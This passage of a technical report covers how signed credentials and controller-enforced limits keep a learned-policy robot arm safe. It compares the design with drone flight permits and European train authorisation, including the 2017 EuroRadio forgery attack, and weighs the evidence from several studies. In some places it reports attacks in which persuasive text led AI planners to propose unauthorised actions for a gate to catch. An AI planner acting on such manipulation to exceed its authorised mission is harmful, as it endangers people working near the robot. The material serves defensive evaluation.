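Ratify's session tokens can add to the delay, because the documented checks for requests that use them don't include revocation. If a token lasts an hour and the application doesn't check for revocation separately, the arm may keep its permission for up to an hour after the manager revokes it.

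A changed limit can take even longer to take effect. Suppose the manager signs a new credential for 0.3 m/s because new staff have arrived. The old credential for 0.5 m/s is still valid, and the planning software could keep presenting it. The lower limit becomes binding only when the old credential expires or every verifier receives notice of its withdrawal. If the old credential has a lifetime of 24 hours, the longest that Helixar Labs originally recommended for HDP, the lower limit might not be binding until the next day.

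Even then, the arm may be halfway through a chunk of actions that the policy computed under the old limit. A shield that receives the new value could slow the remaining actions, but a verifier that checks only new requests couldn't. Lowering the safety limit on a Universal Robots arm requires a restart, unless engineers have already stored 0.3 m/s as the Reduced speed limit, in which case the change takes up to 500 ms.

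### How often should the verifier check?

In a ten-minute mission, the arm picks up 200 boxes, each with one three-second command. The table uses 1.2 ms for each full credential check. It shows how long the arm could continue, at most, after the manager withdraws the credential, first with up-to-date status at every check and then with a list that the verifier refreshes once a minute.

| Frequency of the check | Number of checks | Total computing time | Longest continuation, current status | Longest continuation, list refreshed each minute |
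|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per mission | 1 | 1.2 ms | 10 min | 11 min |
| Once per command | 200 | 0.24 s | 3 s | 63 s |
| Every 50 ms control cycle | 12,000 | 14.4 s | 0.05 s | 60.05 s |

Checking status once per command instead of once per mission helps whether the status is current or comes from the minute-old list. Increasing the frequency to once per control cycle helps much only if the status is current. With the minute-old list, this increase requires 60 times as many checks and shortens the continuation by about 5%.

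Getting the current status every cycle would mean sending a request over the network 20 times a second and waiting for each reply. A reply that usually takes 10 ms may occasionally take a second, which would stall the control loop. The arm's inner loop computes torques 1,000 times a second, so its 1 ms cycle is too short even for the 1.2 ms needed for the signatures.

A verifier can avoid this by verifying the signatures once, at the start of the mission, and then comparing each command with the limits it has stored, as Chepuri and Srivastava suggest for AuthGuard-R. A background program listens for withdrawals and sets a flag in memory when one arrives. The control software can check that flag every cycle, which takes far less than a microsecond. A withdrawal then takes effect about as fast as the network delivers it, and a slow network doesn't delay the motors.

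Ratify's signed challenge needs similar care, because a robot moving at 0.5 m/s can travel 150 m within its five-minute limit. An application that needs to know the planning software still holds its key when it issues a particular command should set a much shorter limit.

### Fresh information or offline operation

A mobile robot may lose its connection behind a metal shelf, and some factories keep their control networks separate from the internet. Without a connection, the verifier can't receive updates to the list of withdrawn credentials, so the site's operator has to decide how old the list may become before the verifier rejects further commands.

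If the maximum age is one minute and the connection drops for ten, the robot stands idle for at least nine minutes. If the maximum age is an hour, the robot can work through the interruption, but it may also act for up to an hour on a permission that the manager has withdrawn. Short-lived credentials involve the same tradeoff. A credential that expires after five minutes needs no list of withdrawals, but the robot must reach the issuer every five minutes to get a new credential.

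Morrison (2026), in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions*, treats this conflict as unresolved. The document, an Internet-Draft for industrial control systems, is still a work in progress and has no interoperable implementations. It requires each site to declare how long a withdrawal may take to become effective and how old the stored keys for checking signatures may be. The verifier must refuse a command if the keys are too old or if it can't determine the credential's status.

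Morrison acknowledges that an attacker who can't forge a credential may still be able to exploit this rule by blocking the network until the verifier refuses valid commands. Stored revocation data and keys that work offline let the robot keep operating through a short attack, but it then relies on older information. The draft also leaves open how to replace and withdraw those keys across many long-lived machines.

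An offline verifier also depends on its clock. If the clock is ten minutes slow, the verifier accepts an expired credential for ten extra minutes and underestimates the age of its list. Morrison's draft requires each signed command to include a nonce and a timestamp with a maximum age, but the verifier still needs a reasonably accurate clock to check the timestamp.

The site can set a different maximum list age for different actions. An hour-old list might be acceptable for picking up a box, whereas gluing two parts together might require a new answer from the issuer. HDP-P similarly uses a fresh check before actions that people could not practically undo.

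Withdrawing a credential is a poor way to protect a technician who is about to reach into zone A, because the message may be delayed or the robot may be offline. A stop wired to the arm's safety inputs works without the network, and credential checks must not delay it. The technician can use that stop first, and the manager can then withdraw the credential to block new jobs.

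## What have drones and trains shown about authenticated limits?

India's aviation authority and Europe's railways have put physical limits into authenticated messages and relied on onboard equipment to apply them. Both systems resemble the packing station in that someone at a distance decides where a machine may go, and the machine has to act on that decision while it moves. However, neither system was built for learned policies.

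### India's signed flight permission

India adopted its first rules for "No Permission, No Takeoff" (NPNT) in December 2018 as part of Digital Sky, the platform through which the country's aviation authority registers drones and approves flights. *Privaros* (Beck, Vijeev and Ganapathy, 2020), a paper on privacy controls for delivery drones, describes the procedure. An operator marks the intended flight area on a map. The authority's server checks it against no-fly zones, such as military sites, and height limits that become stricter closer to an airport. If the server approves the flight, it issues a signed file called a permission artefact, which the drone must validate before taking off.

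The Quality Council of India (QCI) developed a test for drones with this feature. The test's user guide, *NPNT Test Tool*, includes a sample artefact and lists the faults that a drone must detect before it arms, or readies its motors for flight.

| Field in the artefact | Sample value | Fault in the arming test |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Maker's identifier and registration number | Either one is wrong |
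| Operator | Identifier | Wrong operator |
| Area | Four corner points, roughly 100 by 140 m | Drone is outside the area |
| Time window | 8 hours in July 2021 | Current time is outside the window |
| Maximum altitude | 200 feet (61 m) | None |
| Number of take-offs | 10 | None |
| Signature | RSA with SHA-256 | Invalid signature |

As in a Ratify credential, the signature covers the zone's corner points and not just the zone's name. The drone compares these points with its own measured position, whereas the HDP-P guard relies on values the requester declares. The artefact contains no speed limit.

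The protection also depends on where the check runs. Beck and colleagues describe two levels of certification. A Level 0 drone keeps its secret key in ordinary software, while a Level 1 drone keeps it in trusted hardware. That hardware also validates the permission, so an attacker who takes over the rest of the software can't simply switch the check off.

### What the official test checked

In the arming test, the tester loads six artefacts one after another. One is valid, and the drone must arm. The other five contain faults that the tool picks at random, and the drone must refuse each one and report the right error. The guide lists six types of fault, so a single run leaves out at least one, and a drone could pass without receiving a forged signature.

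The tester then makes four flights with a valid artefact. Two are ordinary, one leaves the permitted area and returns, and one continues past the end of the time window. During a breach, the drone must record its position, altitude and the time at least once a second. It signs the finished log with its own key and includes a value from the previous log, so a missing flight leaves a visible gap in the sequence.

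In one sample log, the drone flies outside the area for 14 seconds at a height of about 59 m, returns, and lands a minute and a half later. This is the test's expected result. The procedure doesn't require the drone to turn back, hover or land by itself. A drone that always stopped short of the boundary couldn't produce the log that the tester has to upload.

The test therefore shows that a drone does not arm when it detects a fault in its permission and that it records a later breach, but not that it stays inside the permitted area.

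The signed log has limits too, because the signature can't show that the drone recorded everything it should have. In the sample log of the late flight, the drone makes seven entries after the permitted time ends, then none for the 58 seconds before it lands.

A drone with a missing artefact stays safely on the ground, but a forged artefact is more dangerous. Someone with the authority's signing key could approve a flight over a military site. The drone would arm there and record no breach, because it compares its position with the forged boundary. A false satellite signal could have a similar effect even with a genuine artefact. The arming test also does not cover permissions that the authority withdraws after the operator has loaded them.

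### What became of the requirement

The sample artefact dates from July 2021. A month later, India's Drone Rules 2021 changed NPNT from a standing requirement into one that the government may impose later. To impose it, the government must publish a notification and give drone owners at least six months to comply. The same provision covers tracking beacons and geofencing, which keeps a drone within set boundaries.

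It is unclear whether such a requirement is in force at the end of 2026. NPNT is therefore a useful example of a signed permission with a published test, but not evidence of how drones in India operate today.

### Why NASA kept Safeguard separate from the autopilot

Safeguard, a NASA prototype, addresses how to stop a drone before it crosses a boundary, which the Indian flight tests leave out. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, describe it as an independent device that fits on almost any small or medium-sized drone. Before the flight, the operator loads one area the drone must stay in and any number of areas it must avoid. Each area is a polygon with a minimum and maximum altitude.

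Safeguard calculates two more boundaries inside the permitted area. The terminate boundary lies at a distance ε from the edge, where ε is the farthest the drone could travel after its motors lose power. The warning boundary lies farther in, at a distance ρε from the edge, where ρ is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses. At the warning boundary, the pilot or autopilot gets a chance to turn back. If the drone continues to the terminate boundary, Safeguard sends a signal to end the flight.

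For a rough estimate of ε, suppose the drone falls freely from height h while it keeps its horizontal speed v. Without wind or air resistance,

ε = v √(2h/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². At 10 m/s and a height of 60 m, the drone would travel about 35 m before it hit the ground. With ρ = 1.5, the warning would come 52 m from the edge. A drone crossing the 100 m width of India's sample area at that speed would receive the warning about halfway across. At 2 m/s, ε shrinks to 7 m and the warning distance to about 10 m. Safeguard adjusts both distances during the flight.

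Ending the flight can mean cutting the power over an empty field, or cutting the power and opening a parachute where people may be below. Dill and colleagues took the idea from the Simplex architecture.

Safeguard runs outside the autopilot for reasons of safety and cost. Drone makers usually run the geofence on the autopilot's processor and operating system, with the same sensors, so a single failure can disable both. In 2010, a US Navy MQ-8 Fire Scout stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. Most commercial autopilots also don't meet aviation safety standards, and certifying one small, separate device should cost less than certifying the whole drone.

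Safeguard has its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter, because a separate computer would offer little protection if it relied on the same faulty position data as the drone. Tall buildings can block or reflect satellite signals, so the designers also tested a second source of position data that uses radio transmitters on the ground. They accept that Safeguard's functions could run inside a drone that already has high-grade sensors, but say this would provide less assurance.

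The designers have proved that many of the functions that compare positions with polygons are correct. The proofs assume exact numbers, but a computer rounds them. To see whether rounding causes errors, the designers compared the program with its mathematical specification on 500 polygons, with 200 points for each. Where the two disagreed about whether a point was inside a polygon, they checked that the point was very close to an edge.

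They have also flown Safeguard on several types of multi-rotor drone, including close to buildings. In many of these flights, the terminate signal made the drone land, which spared the aircraft. In others, the signal wasn't connected to anything. The flights are therefore better evidence that Safeguard can detect boundaries than that it can cut power in an emergency.

Safeguard enforces whatever polygon the operator loads. Dill and colleagues apply aviation data standards, which require a record of each boundary's source and evidence that nobody has altered it, but they don't describe a signed permission from an authority. If an operator loaded a polygon over a military site, Safeguard would reliably enforce the wrong boundary. NPNT's signed artefact could expose that mistake, and Safeguard could stop the boundary crossings that the Indian test only records.

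### How a movement authority limits a train

The European Train Control System (ETCS) gives permission in smaller portions. *Movement authority*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, defines the term as a train's permission to travel to a given point, subject to the limits of the track and other infrastructure.

*An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside Communication* (Chothia, Ordean and colleagues, 2017) explains how a train receives a movement authority on a Level 2 line, where radio can replace signals beside the track. Trains regularly report their positions to a radio block centre, a control centre that typically covers a radius of about 70 km. They measure position from balises, small transponders fixed to the track, and use an odometer between them. Each report includes a margin for the odometer's error. If the track ahead is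 clear, the centre sends the movement authority.

An example permission in the paper lets a train travel at up to 200 km/h for 50 km. It encodes the speed as 40, in steps of 5 km/h, and the distance as 5,000, in units of 10 m. Other fields can limit how long the permission lasts and describe an overlap, a stretch of track beyond the end point.

At 200 km/h, the train uses up this permission in 15 minutes. If no extension arrives, it has to stop at the end of the 50 km. The manager's credential at the packing station instead lets the arm move at 0.5 m/s any number of times until it expires, so the arm can keep running until then if a withdrawal notice is lost.

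### How the on-board computer supervises braking

According to ERA's *Braking curves*, the ETCS on-board computer monitors the train's position and speed, and commands the train's brakes if the train might otherwise exceed a limit. The computer uses a braking curve, which ERA's *Braking curve* defines as a prediction of how speed will fall with distance. The prediction uses a mathematical model of the train's brakes and the track ahead.

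In the simplest case, with constant deceleration a and remaining distance d, the braking-distance rule gives the highest speed from which the train can still stop:

v = √(2ad)

A train that can brake at 0.7 m/s² needs about 2.2 km to stop from 200 km/h. To stop within 1 km, it can go no faster than about 135 km/h, and to stop within 100 m, no faster than about 43 km/h. On a 1% downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration to about 0.6 m/s², and the stopping distance from 200 km/h grows to almost 2.6 km.

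The real calculation is more detailed. The handbook for ERA's braking-curve calculator (2024) lists inputs such as the gradient, stretches with poor grip and stretches where certain brakes must not operate. ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2022) has separate examples for high-speed, conventional passenger and freight trains.

The computer derives several limits from the braking curve. As the train approaches its end point, the driver first sees an indication that the permitted speed will soon fall. If the train goes too fast, the computer warns the driver before it commands the brakes. This resembles a Simplex monitor, with the driver in place of the learned policy. The driver can choose any speed below the limits, and the computer's response doesn't depend on why a driver has exceeded one.

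The braking model in ETCS can still be wrong. In its 2015 project *Emergency Brake Valves Performance on ERTMS Lines*, the International Union of Railways (UIC) warned that the requirements for emergency brake valves didn't guarantee the response time that ETCS assumes. At 200 km/h, each extra second before the brakes take hold adds 56 m to the stopping distance.

### How EuroRadio authenticates a message

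An attacker could send a radio message, so the train has to check a movement authority before relying on it. The EuroRadio protocol makes this possible by adding a message authentication code, a short value that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and rejects the message if the values differ.

Unlike a digital signature, this code can't show an outsider who wrote the message, because both sides hold the key and either could have produced it. It would be a poor choice for NPNT's flight logs, which an inspector has to be able to verify, but it is enough for a train that only needs to check that a message came from its own control centre.

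Under UNISIG's *EuroRadio FIS* (2023), a specification from a group of railway signalling manufacturers, a train and the control centre exchange random numbers when they connect. Each side combines these numbers with a long-term key to derive the keys for that session. The authentication code on each message also covers the receiver's identity and the message's direction, so an attacker can't redirect the message to another train or send it back to its source. A timestamp inside the message protects against replay.

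The long-term key has an expiry date, but EuroRadio checks it only before a connection begins, so the connection stays open if the key expires during a journey. Ratify's session tokens raise a similar problem, because permission can remain valid after the event that should have ended it.

Emergency stop messages don't need an authentication code. They can make a train stop but can't allow it to go farther, so the designers prioritized fast delivery. Cancelling an emergency stop does require a code. An attacker could use this exception to disrupt traffic, and Chothia and colleagues describe it as a flaw. But a false stop usually causes a delay, whereas a false movement authority could cause a collision. The same reasoning applies at the packing station, where anyone should be able to stop the arm but only the manager should be able to raise its speed limit.

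### The weakness found in 2017

Chothia and colleagues found that someone who recorded enough radio traffic could eventually forge a movement authority. EuroRadio's authentication code is only 64 bits long, so two different messages will occasionally have the same code. This would be harmless in a well-designed system, but EuroRadio computes most of the code with DES, a 1970s cipher whose keys are short enough to find by trying them all.

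A coincidence could therefore reveal one of the three keys in use. With that key alone, an attacker can't calculate the code for a message of their choice. But the message format allows optional text for the driver, and the researchers used it to make a false movement authority match a code they had already seen.

An attacker would have to record about 610 million messages, or 19.5 gigabytes, from a single session to have a 1% chance of a coincidence. At the 10 kilobits per second that the paper assumes, one train would take about 180 days to send that much. (The paper says 23 days, which would be correct for 10 kilobytes per second.) But a train gets new session keys whenever it starts up or connects to another control centre, so an attack on one train is unlikely to succeed.

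An attacker could instead monitor every train in a country. Chothia and colleagues estimate that, with 4,000 trains a day and ten-hour sessions, the attacker would have a 1% chance of success after 45 days and a 50% chance after eight years. The attacker would also have to break the radio's own weak encryption, find the key while the session is still open, and prevent the control centre from correcting the false message.

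The researchers demonstrated the forgery with messages they generated themselves and didn't attack a train. Network Rail and Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board agreed that EuroRadio would be unsafe with a faster radio system. They accepted that nationwide monitoring was possible in theory, but thought it would be harder than breaking into a key management centre or bribing staff.

The on-board computer could not protect the train from a successful forgery. Its odometer would be accurate and its brakes would work, but it would correctly calculate a braking curve to the wrong place. The train has no sensor that detects whether the next 50 km of track are free, so it depends entirely on the message for that information.

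Chothia and colleagues proposed changing the session keys after 4,496 messages. This would keep the chance of a coincidence at about one in a million, even if an attacker monitored 5,000 sessions a day for a year. They also tested replacements for the code itself. One modern method, HMAC-SHA-256, took 4.6 microseconds per message, compared with 10.3 for the existing method. A train at 200 km/h moves about half a millimetre in 10 microseconds, so neither method noticeably affects stopping distance. The obstacle is the cost of updating every train and control centre together.

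### What later specifications changed

The 2023 edition of EuroRadio still uses the DES-based code, but UNISIG's *ERTMS End-to-End Security* (2023) adds a layer of protection around it using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects websites. The train and the control centre identify themselves with certificates, and TLS detects any change to a message on the way. Encryption is optional because the main purpose is to confirm where a message came from and that nobody has changed it.

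The TLS layer fails closed when a connection begins, so the two sides must not connect if a certificate has been withdrawn or its status is unknown. Information about withdrawn certificates can still be out of date, because one permitted method lets a server store status reports and refresh them every 1 to 100 hours, with a default of 10. At the packing station, a ten-hour delay would last longer than a shift.

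UNISIG kept the security layer separate from the safety layer so that engineers can update the security without getting the safety functions reapproved. This matters for trains and other equipment that stays in service for decades, because a cipher may become weak long before the equipment wears out.

EU-Rail's *Migration Guideline* (2026), guidance from the European Union's rail research partnership, explains that ETCS uses the new TLS layer only over the new 5G radio system. Trains that still use the older GSM-based radio continue to rely on EuroRadio's own code. The older radio's slow data rate gives them some protection because it limits how many messages an attacker can collect.

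### Where the comparison with a robot arm fails

A train runs on a surveyed track, so a single distance describes how far it may go, and balises along the track correct its measured position. The packing arm moves in three dimensions, and its elbow can leave zone A while its gripper stays inside. The boxes on its table have not been surveyed and change every few seconds.

A train's braking is also easier to predict than a robot arm's. Engineers can measure how a type of train brakes and add a margin for slopes and poor grip, whereas an arm's stopping distance depends on its pose, speed and load. The margins also differ in size, since Safeguard can end a flight 35 m before a boundary, while the Simplex monitor in the earlier example had less than 9 cm to stop the arm.

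A movement authority also reflects recent conditions on the track, because the control centre sends it only when the track ahead is clear of other trains. The manager's credential may be hours old and doesn't show whether someone has just reached into zone A. ETCS wouldn't detect a person on the track either, but railways reduce that danger by keeping people off the line. That isn't possible at a workstation where people and the arm work side by side.

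Finally, neither a flight permission nor a movement authority limits contact force. Drones and trains are supposed to avoid touching anything in their path, so limits on position and, for trains, speed are mostly enough. The packing arm has to touch every box it lifts, and whether it stays within its 45 N limit depends on what happens at the moment of contact. Neither system offers a tested way to put such a limit into a message and enforce it.

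## How strong is the evidence for each layer?

Evidence for signed limits comes mostly from proofs and software tests, while evidence for enforced limits also includes hardware assessment and trials with moving robots. Each kind of evidence supports different conclusions about the packing station.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Can an attacker change 45 N to 450 N without breaking the signature scheme? | AuthGuard-R |
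| Conformance tests | Do different verifiers make the same decision about the same credential? | Ratify |
| Proof about a control model | Does the arm stay in zone A if it moves as the equations predict? | Barrier functions and Simplex |
| Functional-safety assessment | How often will random component faults disable the speed limit? | Universal Robots arms |
| Trials with robots or simulators | How often did the arm hit something under the tested conditions? | Multi-link shield |

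### What the authorisation proofs assume

Chepuri and Srivastava state their main proof for AuthGuard-R as a game. The attacker controls the planner and may obtain genuine signatures on any missions they choose. They win if the gate accepts a mission that nobody signed, or an action that a signed mission doesn't permit. The proof shows that

P(attacker wins) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(two missions with the same hash)

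With a sound signature scheme and hash function, both terms on the right are negligible.

The formula has no term for software errors. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that the program comparing an action with the mission always decides correctly. Their prototype, about 1,800 lines of Python, passes its 16 unit tests. This is some evidence for the assumption, but the proof doesn't cover the code.

The proof also assumes that two different missions never encode to the same bytes. If the encoder dropped the number from a force limit, as Ratify's Go version does for constraint types it doesn't recognise, missions for 45 N and 450 N would have the same valid signature. An attacker could then swap them without forging anything. The encoded mission must also match what the operator meant. When the low-battery condition was missing from a mission, the gate enforced the incomplete version, as the theorem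 predicts.

The proof also takes the robot state supplied by the software as given, so if someone knocks the packing station's camera out of position, the gate may approve a movement that ends outside zone A. Chepuri and Srivastava use "negligible" only for cryptographic failures such as forgery and say researchers must measure localisation errors and software bugs separately.

### What Ratify's shared test cases show

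Ratify's *Conformance suite* describes the 59 cases that every version of the software has to pass. Each case is a file with the inputs and either the exact bytes to sign, the expected decision, or both. Fourteen cases contain valid proofs and 11 contain proofs that the verifier must reject, for example because someone changed the expiry time after signing. The verifier also has to give the right reason for each rejection.

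The suite is good evidence on some security questions. Six cases combine valid, invalid and missing signatures, and the verifier may accept only the one where both are valid. Software that passes them won't accept a credential if an attacker has stripped its post-quantum signature.

The Go version generates the expected results, so a mistake in it can become the expected result for every other language. The test cases are also stored in JSON, which cannot represent NaN, so no case can reveal that the speed check accepts NaN.

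The test program for Ratify's Rust version reads the robot's current speed from the test file and passes it to the verifier, with no motor or sensor involved. When the expected answer is "revoked", the program also tells the verifier which credential the issuer has withdrawn. A pass shows that the verifier acts on a revocation notice, but not that the notice would reach a robot in time.

### What the control proofs assume

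A barrier proof holds only if the positions are correct, the model of the arm's motion is accurate and the command satisfies every constraint. When Agarwal and Raghunathan gave the multi-link shield the exact shape and position of stationary hazards, the collision rate fell from 25.19% but was still 14.44%, so correct positions alone were not enough to prevent all collisions.

The motion model is one possible reason. The simulated arm has seven joints, so its elbow can move while the gripper follows the same path. The shield's prediction uses one combination of joint speeds for each gripper movement, but the arm's controller may use another. The forearm can then come closer to the hazard than predicted.

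A Simplex proof holds only if the fallback controller performs as modelled. With a 50 ms prediction, Jäger and colleagues' parcel robot always stayed within its limit in simulations that followed the model's equations, but the physical robot often exceeded the limit.

Even a proof whose assumptions hold covers only part of the system. As Or points out, a barrier condition doesn't determine whether the state estimate is valid or whether the site permits the action. Zheng and colleagues argue that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. They list combining different kinds of evidence as an open research problem.

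### What a certified failure rate leaves out

Universal Robots states a dangerous-failure rate below 1.8E-07 per hour for each safety function, or less than one dangerous failure in about 630 years of continuous operation. No arm has run that long, so engineers calculate such rates from component data, the share of faults that self-tests detect, and an allowance for faults that affect both channels at once.

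Confirming the figure with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 16.6 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, equivalent to 1,000 arms running day and night for almost two years. Calculating the figure is more practical, but the result depends on the component data and on the assumptions about shared faults.

The hardware failure rate stays the same if an engineer enters a speed limit of 2.0 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. Such mistakes can matter more than hardware faults even if they are rare. An arm that runs 4,000 hours a year has at most about a 0.07% chance per year that a given safety function fails dangerously. If one installation in 1,000 had a wrong speed limit, that error would be more likely than the hardware failure. Universal Robots tells users to "verify and validate all parameter settings", which leaves this risk with the site.

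A failure rate also covers only the equipment included in the calculation. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, examined a stop system with a light curtain, an emergency stop button, a safety PLC and a wireless link. They could calculate the reliability of this external chain, but not the reliability of the humanoid's response to the stop signal. The usual certified response cuts the power, which would make a balancing robot fall. The researchers therefore don't claim certification for the complete stop.

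### How much 109 rejections can establish

AuthGuard-R's gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that the planners proposed in the live attack trials. A perfect score can still come from an imperfect gate. If the gate missed a proportion p of such actions, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no miss would be

(1 − p)^109

This falls to 5% when p is about 2.7%, so 2.7% is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate for similar actions could be zero, and ten times as many rejections would lower the bound to 0.27% without any change to the gate.

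The trials were probably less independent than the formula assumes. The 109 actions came from 16 different combinations of two planners, two attack methods and five types of change. The gate follows fixed rules, so testing the same action ten times in the same state reveals no more than testing it once. If all the actions within each combination were effectively copies, there would be only 16 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise to about 17%. The effective number of independent trials lies somewhere between 16 and 109.

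An adaptive attacker makes even the lower bound less useful. In the adaptive trials, the attacking model searched for text that would persuade the planner, not for an action that the gate would misjudge. Someone who found such an action, perhaps through an error in the normaliser, could use it repeatedly. The gate's miss rate against that attacker could be close to 100%, even if it rejected nearly everything else.

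The count also depends on the definition of a miss. All 109 rejected actions were outside the signed mission. In an early test, the gate accepted a return to base that the signed mission permitted but the researchers had not intended to allow.

### How much 16 physical episodes can establish

With the multi-link shield, the physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes, or about 19% (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 46%). Without the shield, it touched the hazard in 11 of 16 (95% confidence interval about 41% to 89%).

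These intervals overlap slightly, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance. Agarwal and Raghunathan report the counts without a significance test. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in about 1% of experiments if the shield had no effect and the episodes were independent. The trial is reasonable evidence that the shield helps, but weak evidence of how much it helps.

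Their simulations are larger, with 3,744 shielded episodes across the six conditions. But the episodes come from 17 scenes, and episodes in the same scene tend to have similar results, so the margin of error on the average collision rate of 27.27% is wider than the 1.4 percentage points that independent episodes would give. For the same reason, Agarwal and Raghunathan average the results within each scene before comparing methods, which leaves 17 averages for their tests.

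Task success was 62.93% without the shield and 61.38% with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two methods perform equally well, because the data can't rule out a difference of more than 3 percentage points. A site operator who needs to know whether the shield slows production would need more evidence.

### Why the three figures have no common scale

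| Figure | Event | Counted per | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2.7% | Gate accepts an action outside the mission | Unauthorised action proposed | 109 trials |
| 4% to 46% | Arm touches the hazard | Episode with a hazard in the arm's path | 16 trials |
| Below 1.8E-07 | Safety function fails dangerously | Hour of operation | Calculation |

The layer with the smallest number does not necessarily give the best protection. To turn the 2.7% into an hourly rate, an engineer would need to know how often the planner proposes an unauthorised action. For the same gate, the upper bound is about 0.00004 accepted unauthorised actions per hour if the planner proposes one a month, and 1.6 per hour if it proposes one a minute during an attack.

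The consequences also differ. An accepted unauthorised action may put the wrong box in a parcel without touching anyone, a touch may be a light tap on a bottle, and most failures of a safety function would hurt nobody. To compare the layers, researchers would have to count the same outcome, such as contact with a dummy hand above a chosen force, under the same conditions.

### A fair test

A direct comparison would use the same robot, learned policy, tasks, faults and attacks in four set-ups: no added protection, a credential check alone, controller enforcement alone, and both together. The unprotected set-up would show how often the faults cause harm. The combined set-up would show whether the layers prevent different failures or mostly the same ones.

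*PACE* (2026), a study of software agents, uses this kind of design, testing all eight combinations of its three layers of protection on the same cases. It also warns that an attack that never succeeds without protection can't be used to test whether a defence helps. The packing-station test would therefore need attacks that work on the unprotected robot.

The faults should test both layers. Researchers could put a misleading label on a box, declare 0.2 m/s for a movement that reaches 0.75 m/s, or move a dummy hand into the arm's path after the credential check. Other trials could use a withdrawn credential, a shifted camera or a command that bypasses the verifier. The test area would need a fence, and the safety-rated limits would have to be wide enough that they don't trigger in the set-ups without controller enforcement.

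Some trials should repeat the same action and change only whether it is permitted. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi's *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) used this method with AI agents that operate devices such as cameras and locks, mostly in a simulated environment. It compared each permitted request with forbidden versions that asked for the same action but changed one condition, such as a resident's consent. At the packing station, the arm could attempt the same pick at 0.4 m/s twice, first with a credential that allows up to 0.5 m/s and then with one that allows up to 0.3 m/s.

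Zhan and colleagues found that testing only permitted requests can miss a serious loss of protection. When they removed instructions that the agents didn't need for permitted tasks, forbidden actions took effect in 43 to 108 of 108 trials, depending on the model. A check immediately before execution reduced this to zero for all four models, but one model then completed too few permitted tasks to pass. A fair robot test should therefore include permitted tasks as well as attempts at forbidden actions.

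Zhan and colleagues separately record the model's proposal, the check's decision and the outcome. For the packing arm, an independent instrument should measure speed, position and contact force, because the robot's own report may be wrong. A robot that refuses every job would look perfectly safe if safety were the only measure reported. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends reporting safety gains together with task success, delay, intervention frequency and recovery success.

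Sixteen episodes per set-up would be too few. If contact occurred in 19% of episodes with controller enforcement alone and 10% with a credential check added, researchers would need about 240 independent episodes per set-up for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To show with 95% confidence that the verifier misses fewer than 1% of a given class of attacks, they would need to test it on about 300 independent attacks without a miss.

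### The closest existing study

No published study appears to have made this comparison with signed credentials and a physical robot. The closest is *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which compared six ways of supervising a simulated UR5e arm on a mobile base. Two of them, modelled on the earlier systems AutoRT and RoboGuard, had the same results and share a row in the table.

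| Set-up | Unauthorised requests stopped | Violations detected during execution |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% |
| AutoRT-style or RoboGuard-style checks before execution | 96.2% | 0% |
| Checks inside each robot skill | 59.5% | 35.1% |
| Full system, with checks before and during execution | 96.2% | 61.3% |

The pattern fits the difference between permission and motion, but much of it follows from the design. The set-ups with 0% in the last column have no component that could detect a violation during execution. In the full system, the monitor detects a violation at random, with a probability that Qin and colleagues set to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the environment. These settings average 60%, so the result of 61.3% mainly reflects them and doesn't show how well a real monitor would detect excessive speed or force.

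Qin and colleagues also removed individual components from the full system. Without the monitor, the system still stopped 97.2% of unauthorised requests but detected no violations during execution. They didn't test the monitor with both preliminary checks removed, so the study has no results for runtime enforcement alone. It also didn't include signed credentials, a barrier function or a Simplex monitor.

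Chepuri and Srivastava didn't test their hand-written attacks with the authorisation gate alone. The safety gate accepted all of those attacks by design, so the experiment also couldn't show how many dangerous but authorised actions it would stop.

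## How can a signed limit reach a controller without weakening its protection?

A site can connect credentials to the controller by treating the speed limit in a credential as a request. The verifier checks the signature and expiry, then passes the limit to the controller. The controller compares it with the limits it already holds and enforces the lowest of them all while the robot moves. A credential can therefore slow the robot down but can't let it move faster than its safety settings allow.

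### The lowest limit applies

Suppose four speed limits apply to the packing arm at the same moment.

| Limit | Value | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine cap | 1.0 m/s | A design change by the manufacturer |
| Site limit | 0.5 m/s | A safety engineer, after a new risk assessment |
| Credential limit | 0.8 m/s | A new credential from the manager |
| Limit while a person is near | 0.3 m/s | A safety-rated scanner that finds the area clear |

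The arm may move at

v = min(1.0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3) = 0.3 m/s

When the person leaves, the last limit no longer applies and the arm may move at up to 0.5 m/s, the site limit. The credential's limit of 0.8 m/s has no effect because it is higher. If the manager signs a new credential for 0.2 m/s, the arm slows to 0.2 m/s even with nobody nearby. If a thief signs one for 5 m/s, the arm still can't exceed 0.5 m/s. Ratify combines the limits in a delegation chain in the same way, but here the calculation also includes unsigned limits.

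Industrial equipment already follows similar rules. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a recommendation from the German automotive industry association VDA, applies the lowest maximum speed where speed zones overlap. Schneider Electric's *SLS1 to SLS4* describes a safety module with up to four speed limits. The lowest limit must have the highest priority, and the module doesn't start operating if an engineer configures the limits in another order.

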